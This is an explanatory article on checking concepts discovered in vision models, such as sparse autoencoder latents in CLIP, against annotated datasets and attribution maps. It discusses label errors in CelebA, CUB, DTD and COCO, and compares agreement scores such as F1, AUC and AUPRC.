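# Evaluating discovered concepts in vision models against annotated attributes and attribution maps

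## Discovered concepts and the two ways of checking them

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs something useful about it, such as a class name or a list of numbers for searching a photo library. It has many layers, and each one turns the picture into a new, large set of numbers called the layer's activations. Training, not a designer, determines what these numbers represent, and the trained model comes with no description of what they mean.

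Concept discovery methods break a vision model's activations into parts that people might recognise, such as stripes, beaches or smiles, without a list of what to look for. A *discovered concept* is a unit, or a direction in activation space, that someone proposes as representing something recognisable. These proposals can easily be wrong, so researchers check them in two ways. They compare *when* the concept is active with human labels, and they examine *where* in the image it is active and which pixels cause the activation.

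### How an image model represents a picture

In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with high numbers where the filter's pattern occurs. Stacking the channels gives each position in the grid a list of numbers, one per channel.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the newer design, the vision transformer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches and treats them the way a language model treats words. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, with patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For a 224 × 224 image and 14-pixel patches, this gives a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a learned linear map converts into a vector of 1,024 numbers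 (in the "Large" version of the model). The model adds a code for the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. The class token belongs to no patch and ends up summarising the whole image. All 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers.

In each of those layers, a step called self-attention lets every vector take in a weighted mix of all the others. The vector for a patch in the top left corner can therefore carry information from the bottom right after a single layer. Information travels more slowly across the grid in a convolutional network, because each filter only reaches its neighbours. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats a position in a convolutional network and a patch in a transformer as the same kind of object, one vector tied to one place. This lets discovery methods work on both designs, but the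 tie is loose in a transformer because self-attention mixes in information from other patches.

Research in this field often uses two models, CLIP and DINOv2. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder, on 400 million image-text pairs they gathered from the internet. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's DINOv2 on 142 million images without text. They trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of earlier students, in two tasks. In one, the two networks get different crops of the same picture. In the other, the student must match the teacher's output at patches hidden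 from the student. They argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so a model that learns from captions may lose detail. If so, the choice of model limits which concepts any method can discover.

### Three ways of finding concepts

The simplest method is to interpret the network's own units one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and found units that respond to curves at particular angles and to dog heads in any pose. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already automated the process by scoring every unit against images with labelled regions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found single units easier to interpret than the directions of a random basis of equal power. But many units are *polysemantic*: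 they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle feature common to all three. They explain this by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units.

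If that is right, the thing to search for is a direction, a particular mixture of units. Clustering is one way to search. An early system, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network by itself, and groups the resulting activations; each group counts as a concept. A segment can belong to only one group, which is awkward for a segment that shows both sand and turtle. Factorisation removes the restriction. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, put the activations of $n$ image crops into a matrix $A$, one row per crop, and look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

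$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept directions. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop, and the squared norm adds up the squared errors over all entries. For the class "chain saw", the factorization gave directions that seem to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that clustering is a special case of the same problem. K-means clustering assigns each crop a single concept, principal component analysis gives nearly every crop some of every concept, and the non-negative factorization falls in between.

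The usual tool today is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It belongs to the same family: *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes it as a factorisation in which a learned function computes the amounts and only a few of them may differ from zero. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, take one activation vector $x$, for instance the 1,024 numbers of one patch. The encoder and decoder are

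$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b,$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and forms one weighted sum for each entry of $z$. The ReLU function then sets every negative sum to zero, which gives "not active" an exact meaning. An entry of the dictionary together with its strength $z_k$ is a *latent*. Latent $k$ owns one row $d_k$ of the decoder matrix, a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of these directions:

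$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k .$$

The first term of the loss penalises any difference between the reconstructed activation and the original, which keeps the latents tied to what the model computed. The second term adds up the latents' strengths and pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If $\lambda$ is too low, hundreds of latents are active on every patch, and if it is too high, the reconstruction is poor.

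SAEs are usually much wider than the layer they are trained on. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) expands CLIP's 1,024 dimensions into 32,768 latents. Later variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

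### Numbered units without names

The loss doesn't measure what latents mean, only how accurately an SAE reconstructs its input from a few of them. An SAE that does this perfectly still yields only latents numbered 1 to 32,768, without labels. Klotz and colleagues conclude that neither the design of an SAE nor the quality of its reconstructions shows that its latents match human concepts, so that match has to be tested separately.

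Researchers commonly name a latent by looking at the few images on which it is most active. This is now very cheap. Choi and Lim paid about $7 to have GPT-4o, a model that reads both images and text, name 3,103 latents from the top five images for each. Their prompt began "Identify the shared concept among images", which presupposes that there is one. Five images out of the 1.28 million in the training set also show only how a latent behaves at its highest activations.

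Suppose the top images for some latent all show a sea turtle on a sandy beach with the sea behind it. "Beach" is the obvious name. But about 75% of the images of leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, come from beaches, and only 15% from under water. Beach, sand, horizon and turtle arrive together, so these pictures cannot tell four quite different latents apart. Other pictures could:

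| If the latent responds to | Turtle on a beach, sea behind | Turtle under water | Desert dune | Ship on the open sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach scenes | active | not active | not active | not active |
| sand | active | not active | active | not active |
| the line where sea meets sky | active | not active | not active | active |
| sea turtles | active | active | not active | not active |

A fifth possibility, not in the table, is that the latent may be polysemantic, with beaches at the top of its activation range and something unrelated, such as beige carpets, lower down. SAEs are meant to eliminate this but only partly succeed, and Choi and Lim still found latents that several unrelated concepts activate. A concept such as "beach" can also be spread over several latents, none of which covers it alone (feature splitting).

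Example images provide only limited evidence of what a unit detects. Natural example images were one of seven arguments Olah and colleagues gave for their claim that certain units detect curves. They also drew artificial curves, rotated the examples until the unit stopped responding, and worked out the algorithm from the network's weights. Nobody can do that by hand for 32,768 latents, so researchers want automated checks.

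### When the concept is active, and where

The first check compares the latent's activity with labels that people have already given to images. An SAE gives one value per patch, so these values must first be combined into one number per image, for instance by averaging. For the supposed beach latent, precision is the share of images activating it that are labelled "beach", and recall is the share of images labelled "beach" that activate it. Both measures include the ordinary and negative cases that a gallery of top images leaves out.

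The check's reliability depends on the mix of images, though. A latent that responds only to turtles would reach a precision of about 75% for "beach" if it were scored only on ImageNet's leatherback images. To reveal that the latent doesn't encode "beach", the test set needs images of turtles away from beaches and images of beaches without turtles. Klotz and colleagues point out more generally that a latent can correlate with an attribute through background cues or things that tend to occur together, without encoding the attribute itself.

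The second check is location. If the latent means "sand", it should be active on the sand. Where a person has outlined the sand pixel by pixel (a segmentation mask), a computer can measure the overlap. One could compare two different kinds of map with this mask, and authors often call both "attribution".

An *activation map* shows how strong the latent is at each patch. It comes straight out of the SAE: 256 patches give 256 values of $z_k$, laid out as a 16 × 16 grid. The "spatial attributions" of Choi and Lim are activation maps in this sense. An *attribution map* answers a different question, namely how much each part of the input contributed to a chosen number. When that number is the latent's activation, the map consists of the values $A(p \mid z_k, I)$, the contribution of input patch $p$ to latent $k$ on image $I$. Computing it means working backwards through the SAE and all the layers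 of the model beneath it, and there are several competing recipes for doing so. (The most familiar attribution maps explain a class score, such as the score for "sea turtle". Those say nothing about any particular latent.)

In a convolutional network, the activation map and the attribution map tend to agree, at least in early layers, because the activation at a position depends on the pixels around it. In a transformer, they can differ. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a latent in CLIP that they named "Despair". On one image, its activation peaks at a patch of bare floor, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Someone looking only at the activation map would have called it a floor latent. The researchers checked the first 100 latents of each layer by hand and found that such mismatches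 were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where about 14% of the latents had one. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and the sample is small. Still, for most latents the activation map seems to be a fair guide to the evidence.

Some latents do not correspond to any particular place in the image. Kim and colleagues report one that responds to the number three, whether the image shows three round objects, two dogs and a person, or the digit 3 on a ball. Its activation falls on seemingly arbitrary patches, and no object's outline would match it. Latents of the class token have no activation map because that token has no position in the image, but one can still compute an attribution map for them. A poor overlap with a mask can therefore mean either that the proposed name is wrong or that the model stores the information away from the evidence for it.

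Neither check shows whether the model uses the concept to produce its output. The SAE only reads the model's activations, so a latent can track beaches accurately while the score for "sea turtle" depends on something else. Testing whether the model uses a concept requires an intervention. Fel and colleagues weaken or remove the concept in the activations, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the output changes.

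## The annotated datasets and the limits of their labels

To check when a latent is active, a researcher needs images that people have labelled. Most evaluators reuse datasets that others built to train and test classifiers, often more than ten years ago, and inherit the mistakes and gaps in the labels. The table lists the commonly used datasets. The first seven have labels for whole images, and the last four mostly have masks.

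| Dataset | Images | Labels | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 9,146 | one of 102 object categories | web searches, with bad results removed by hand |
| DTD | 5,640 | 47 texture words | crowd votes, then a check by the researchers |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 | kind of bird, kind of background | known from the way each picture was assembled |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 40 yes/no facial attributes | a labelling company, procedure unpublished |
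| RAF-DB | 15,339 | one of seven emotions | votes of about 40 people per image |
| Stanford 40 Actions | 9,532 | one of 40 actions | web searches, with selection by hand |
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 312 yes/no bird attributes | one crowdworker per image |
| ADE20K | about 25,000 | masks, 150 categories in the usual benchmark | mostly a single trained annotator |
| COCO | about 123,000 with public labels | masks, 80 kinds of object | crowdworkers, in several stages |
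| COCO-Stuff | the COCO images | adds masks for 91 kinds of background, such as grass | annotators marking small pre-cut regions |
| Broden | 63,305 | 1,197 objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes | merged from ADE20K, Pascal, OpenSurfaces and DTD |

The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) is one of the more carefully annotated datasets, but even its labels are incomplete. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) started from 98 texture words used in psychological research. They dropped words about surface shape ("corrugated") or with no clear look ("messy"), merged near-synonyms, and ended up with 47. For each word they searched the web, had three crowdworkers vote on each candidate picture, checked the best 200 or so themselves, and kept 120. Every picture has one key word, but others may apply too. Marble, for example, can be veined, stratified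 and cracked at once. Asking about all 46 remaining words for every picture would have cost too much, so they asked only about the likely ones, roughly ten per picture. They estimate that this found every applicable word for at least 75% of the images and missed about one word in four for another 20%.

A test that uses only the key word is less reliable because it counts a picture of marble filed under "veined" as a negative example of "cracked", even if the marble is cracked. A latent that correctly responds to the cracks then loses precision.

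### What image labels and masks can test

An image label indicates only that something is present somewhere in the picture. Airplanes are often photographed against the sky, so image labels can't distinguish a latent for airplanes from one for sky unless some pictures show one without the other, such as an airplane in a museum or an empty sky.

Waterbirds contains such pictures by design. It consists of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto forest, bamboo, ocean and lake scenes. Most waterbirds in the training split have water behind them, but the test split also has many waterbirds in forests and land birds over water. A latent that follows the "ocean" label across those pictures is unlikely to be a latent for gulls. However, the pictures are collages, and the dataset covers only one kind of object and four backgrounds.

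A mask avoids the problem in another way, because a single photograph supplies both positive and negative examples. If the airplane and the sky are each outlined, patches inside one outline can be compared with patches inside the other, so it no longer matters much that the two always appear together. A mask can't separate two concepts that occupy the same place, like "zebra" and "stripes". Masks also add nothing where the label covers the whole picture, as Broden's texture and scene labels do.

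Some attributes have no obvious region for an annotator to outline. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced CelebA, examined which image regions mattered to a trained network for each attribute. The regions were small and local for "bags under eyes" and "wearing necklace", but widely spread for "young", "male" and "attractive". Emotions and actions are probably closer to the second group, so the image label may be the only annotation available for checking a concept that represents them. CUB marks each of 15 body parts with a point, which gives less detail than an outline but more than an image label, and is enough to check whether a supposed wing concept is active near the wing.

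### Labels that are wrong or a matter of opinion

CelebA's 40 attributes range from "eyeglasses" to "attractive". Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label the same 1,000 faces. They disagreed on 3 faces for "eyeglasses", 377 for "attractive" and 512 for "high cheekbones", the last being about as many as if both had guessed at random. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

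That experiment shows how consistent labels could be. To see how consistent the published ones are, Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph of a face, copied from different websites. The published labels contradict each other on 12 pairs for "male" and on 860 for "pointy nose". Then they audited the 12 attributes that people can label consistently. Two people labelled at least 500 images with each published value, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Some of the results:

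| Attribute | Wrong among images labelled "yes" | Wrong among images labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The figures for neckties and necklaces may overstate the labelling errors, since the auditors saw cropped faces and the original labellers may have seen the full photographs. Cropping does not explain the figure for baldness, though that attribute is vaguely defined.

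Errors of this size limit the score of even a latent that tracks the attribute perfectly. About 3% of the faces in the duplicate sample are labelled "bald". At the audited error rates, a latent that tracks real baldness perfectly would be active on only 56.6% of these images, because the rest do not show bald people, so its recall would be 0.57. It would also be active on bald people who lack the label, which would lower its precision to about 0.81. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, would be about 0.67, which would look mediocre to a reader who didn't know about the label errors.

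Choi and Lim recognized part of this problem and left out CelebA attributes that they considered subjective or too fine-grained, such as "big lips" and types of facial hair. The 16 they list are mostly hairstyles and accessories. But half of the 16 still fall short of 95% agreement in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the two labellers disagreed about "straight hair" on 369 of 1,000 faces. The other half, which people can label consistently, includes "bald", "necklace" and "necktie".

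Emotions are harder to label than objects such as hats. RAF-DB addresses this by using many labellers for each face, but the single label used in evaluations records only their most common answer. A face that nearly everyone called fearful therefore gets the same label as one that barely half did. Labellers can disagree often even about smiling, which is surely among the easiest expressions to recognise. In CelebA, the two labellers disagreed about it on 141 of the 1,000 faces. Telling fear from surprise is presumably harder, so disagreement among labellers would keep even an accurate "fear" latent from getting a perfect score.

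Even labels for whether an ordinary object is present can be wrong or ambiguous. *RePOPE* (2025) re-examined the COCO labels for 500 images used in a popular test of whether models report objects that aren't there. Among the cases where COCO's labels implied that an object was present, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For absent objects, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Many ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car. COCO's labellers did not treat these cases consistently, so a latent for bears will disagree with some labels whether or not it responds to teddy bears.

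### Two answer keys for the same birds

CUB, from Caltech and the University of California San Diego, is the usual test for fine-grained attributes such as "spotted belly" or "black leg". Its 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern. Klotz and colleagues chose CUB because each photograph has its own labels. They count an average of about 32 attributes per image.

CUB's labels are noisy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which made CUB the standard benchmark for models that predict concepts and then the species, points out that each image was labeled by one crowdworker, who was not a bird expert. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. The paper therefore takes a majority vote within each species: if workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". It then drops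 attributes that remain in fewer than ten species. This leaves 112 attributes, and every bird of a species has the same labels.

CUB has two sets of attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared them for each pair of image and attribute and found that they agree in about 82% of cases. The workers also rated their certainty on a four-point scale. Keeping only the answers with the highest certainty discards 45% of the pairs and raises the agreement to just 84%, so careless guesses are not the main cause of the disagreement.

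In roughly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker recorded an attribute that the species label marks as absent. This happens when females or young birds look different from the majority, or when the worker made a mistake. In the remaining third, the species label includes an attribute that the worker did not record, often because the bird's legs or tail are out of view. Some workers also recorded attributes of parts that are out of view. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which someone filled in the body and the tail.

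Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the species from the per-image labels alone. The best one was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%, so the labels carry useful information. But models given the photographs commonly exceed 70%, and much of what distinguishes the birds is evidently missing from the labels or garbled in them.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) had a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about every CUB photograph, and kept the 45 attributes on which the model matched the labels at least 90% of the time. Some of the mismatches are surely the model's own errors, but an evaluator who reports an average over all 312 attributes is including many on which a competent observer would disagree with the labels.

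Species-level labels are less noisy than per-image labels but have a worse flaw, because anything that identifies the species also predicts all of its attributes, whether or not they are visible. A latent for the face of one woodpecker species would match the label for that species' wing pattern even in pictures where the wing is hidden. Per-image labels are therefore safer for testing discovered concepts, even though they are noisy and produce lower scores.

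### Labels that occur together, and rare ones

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how this flaw affects a model. They trained a model that scores each attribute from small patches of the image, 33 pixels wide, and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the right body part (within 15% of the image's width). With species-level labels, 80% of the head attributes passed this test but only 18% of the body attributes did, because the model was using the head to predict body attributes. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. This test used a model trained on the labels rather than a discovered concept, but the same problem applies to discovered concepts, because attributes that nearly always occur together have nearly identical labels.

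In most of these datasets, the labeled attributes also tend to occur with other features. CelebA's "attractive" correlates with "heavy makeup". Choi and Lim found cats in COCO mostly indoors, dogs near couches, and birds near feeders and trees. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), for which crowdworkers described DTD images in their own words, left out the categories "freckled" and "potholed" because they consist mainly of human faces and road scenes, respectively. A latent for faces therefore matches "freckled" very well on DTD. Distinguishing it from a latent for freckles would require images such as faces without freckles and freckled eggs. One way to get such images is to edit pictures so that only one attribute changes at a time.

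These problems are worse for rare labels. Dogs appear in about 0.5% of ADE20K images, or around 100 of some 20,000. If a fifth of those 100 go into the test split, a dog latent is evaluated on about 20 dog pictures, and a few wrong labels can change the result. Rarity also lowers the scores, even when the labels have no errors.

### A different dataset, a different explanation

In 2023, before SAEs became the usual tool for vision models, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked how much the choice of labelled images affects concept-based explanations. They took a scene classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and explained it twice with the same methods, once using the 19,733 images from ADE20K in Broden and once using Broden's 10,103 images from Pascal, a dataset of everyday objects.

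The two datasets produced very different explanations. One method fits a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the classifier's predictions. With ADE20K, it explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards, and with Pascal, by playthings and roads. Network Dissection, which names single units by their overlap with masks, gave very different names to 60 of 123 units. For example, it named unit 239 "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

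A third method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier on the activations to separate images with a concept from images without it, and uses the classifier's direction to represent the concept. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined, the classifiers worked well on both. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

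Unit 239 may be polysemantic and respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this explanation and found evidence against it, since a name from one dataset usually scored below the method's own threshold on the other. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a concept that is rare in a dataset can score badly there even if the unit responds to it. They suspect that the names differ because the datasets' contents do. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images, 24 times the share in ADE20K. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data. Similarly, the claim that an SAE's "latent 4,071 means horse" is relative to the dataset used to label it, and it needs to be checked on a second dataset before it can be stated without that qualification.

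They also tested the assumption that the concepts used in such explanations are simpler than the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect each labelled concept from the features of a standard network, and scored them by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common labels comparable. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" was easier to detect than "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation.

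The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a whole network was trained to recognise the classes, while the concepts had only one linear layer on top of features learned for something else. Given the later audit, part of CUB's 2.3% probably reflects bad labels more than difficult attributes. Either way, an evaluator who finds no latent for such a label should check that a classifier trained on the label can predict it before attributing the failure to the SAE.

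People have trouble with the labels too. In a study from the same work, most of the 125 crowdworkers ticked the concepts they saw in a picture. They found 71.7% of the concepts labeled as present when the list had 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it had 32. CUB's workers had 312 attributes to consider, though these were sorted into groups.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

The datasets also have a vocabulary gap, because their labels cover only a small part of what a model may represent. Choi and Lim's comparison of their SAE with six image-level datasets is unusually broad, but together these datasets have at most 216 labels: 102 objects, 47 textures, 4 backgrounds, 16 facial attributes, 7 emotions and 40 actions. If each label is matched to one latent, the test can cover at most 7% of the 3,103 latents they named.

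Adding more datasets of the same kind would narrow the gap slowly. In *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, crowdworkers described about 5,400 DTD images in their own words and produced 22,435 different phrases, 655 of which were frequent. DTD labels the same images with 47 words. Many of the phrases describe colour, shape or material, which DTD was not designed to cover, but a model could have a latent for any of them.

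Labels can also be too coarse. Choi and Lim report separate latents for commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and others for planes that are landing or flying, but Caltech-101 has only one airplane category. The military latent has low recall against that label, so it looks like a poor airplane concept even though it may represent military aircraft very well. Klotz and colleagues note that the quality and granularity of the annotations limit how good any match can be.

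A latent that matches no label may be meaningless, or it may represent something that annotators weren't asked about, and the labels alone can't distinguish the two cases. The share of latents that match a label therefore doesn't measure the share that people could understand, since it depends at least as much on the length of the label list. Similarly, an SAE with more matches than another isn't necessarily more interpretable, because the other's latents may represent things that aren't on the list.

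A label that matches a latent well may still be the wrong name for it, because the true concept may be missing from the list and the label may only be the closest one available. If the list includes "freckled" but not "face", a latent that responds to faces will be labelled "freckled".

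## Scores for agreement between a concept and a label

Suppose someone has proposed that a latent stands for "beach", and a dataset labels every image as beach or not beach. Deciding which latent to propose is a separate problem. The usual scores all compare two lists of numbers. For image $i$ out of $n$, let $a_i$ be the latent's activation, combined over the patches into one number, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the image has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Many scores also need a yes/no version of the activation, $b_i$, which is 1 if $a_i$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

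### Scores based on counts

In an example set of 1,000 images, 50 carry the label. The latent is active on 60 images, and 40 of those carry the label. That gives 40 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP), 10 false negatives (FN, labelled images on which the latent is inactive) and 930 true negatives (TN).

| Score | Formula | This latent | A latent that is never active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 | undefined |
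| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.73 | 0 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.57 | 0 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The accuracy of 0.97 is misleadingly high. A latent that is never active gets 0.95, because 950 of the images don't show a beach. The other four scores avoid this problem because they leave out the true negatives.

F1 and IoU always rank latents the same way on a given label, because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). But they can rank SAEs differently when averaged over several labels. An SAE with IoUs of 1 and 0.05 on two labels has a higher mean IoU than one with 0.5 on both (0.525 against 0.5), but a lower mean F1 (0.55 against 0.67).

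F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Klotz and colleagues also use a more general version,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

with $\beta$ below 1, which favours precision. They do this because they combine several latents per label, so no single latent has to find every beach. With $\beta = 0.5$, the latent in the example scores 0.69.

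### Scores based on activation strength

Counts make no distinction between a barely active latent and a strongly active one. Several other scores use the strengths directly.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random labelled image has a higher activation than a random unlabelled one, with ties counting half. For the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), one lowers the threshold step by step from the highest activation to the lowest, computes precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ at each step, and adds up

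$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k .$$

Pearson correlation measures how far the two lists rise and fall together:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(y_i - \mu_y)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_y},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each list's mean and standard deviation. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. The mean activation difference is the average activation on labelled images minus the average on unlabelled ones. It depends on the latent's scale, so doubling every activation doubles it.

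AUC and AUPRC can differ greatly for the same latent. Suppose a "beach" latent actually responds to sand. In a set of 1,000 images, it responds most strongly to 50 desert dunes, then to the 50 beaches, and then to everything else. Each beach ranks above 900 of the 950 images without the beach label, so the AUC is about 0.95. But no threshold gives a precision above 0.5, and the AUPRC is only 0.31.

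McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the exact relation between the two. Let $t$ be the activation of a random labelled image, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of unlabelled images with activations above $t$, $F(t)$ the share of all images above $t$, and $\pi$ the frequency of the label. Then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

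Dividing by $F(t)$ makes false positives count for more when few images have activations that high. Correcting the order of two neighbouring images therefore raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC most near the top. McDermott and colleagues use this to argue against the common claim that AUPRC is simply the better score when positives are rare, and say the choice should depend on which mistakes matter. AUPRC suits someone who wants to use the latent to retrieve beach pictures, but is less obviously right for someone who wants to know what the latent's weaker activations mean.

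Correlation is biased against latents whose strength varies among the images with the label. Suppose a latent is active on exactly the 50 beach images, with strength 1 on half of them and 3 on the rest, perhaps because some beaches fill more of the picture. Its F1, AUC and AUPRC are all 1, but its correlation with the label is 0.89 because the yes/no label is the same for all 50 images.

### Two checks on the scores

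Researchers have used nearly all of these scores, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses 19 existing evaluation methods in one framework, NeuronEval, in which every method compares an activation list with a label list. The methods differ in the score, the source of the labels, the unit of comparison (image, pixel or word) and the dataset. Many studies show people a unit's most strongly activating images and ask whether a proposed name fits them. The framework makes it clear that this measures only precision, because nobody looks at the images on which the unit is inactive.

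The paper swaps the names of precision and recall as they are defined here. It treats the label as a prediction of whether the unit will be active, so its "recall" is the share of activating images that carry the label, which is precision here. It also refers to the AUC and AUPRC defined here as "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC".

The authors then tested 18 scores with two sanity checks. Both start with a label that fits a unit well and corrupt it, which should lower the score. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until about twice as many have it. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs.

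Applied to the beach example, the tests give these expected values (with the activation set to 1 where the latent is active and 0 elsewhere):

| Score | Original labels | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| IoU | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 0.970 | 0.955 | 0.922 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
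| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Removing labels at random leaves recall unchanged, because the latent still finds 80% of the images that remain labeled, so recall alone cannot distinguish "beach" from a random half of the beaches. Doubling the labels by adding 50 arbitrary pictures raises precision slightly, because one of the 20 false positives is likely to receive a label by chance. Precision alone therefore cannot show that the added labels are unrelated to beaches.

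Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on simulated units that match their label perfectly. A score passed if, in every test, it fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of the units. The table gives the averages for the real units under the names used here. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known meanings.

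| Score | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Result | Known units (best is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passed | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passed | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, label as predictor | 96% | 99% | passed | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passed | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passed | 0.81 |
| AUPRC, activation as predictor | 99% | 96% | borderline | 0.69 |
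| Recall | 46% | 100% | failed | 0.80 |
| AUC, activation as predictor | 53% | 100% | failed | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | failed | 0.70 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | failed | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | failed | 0.72 |

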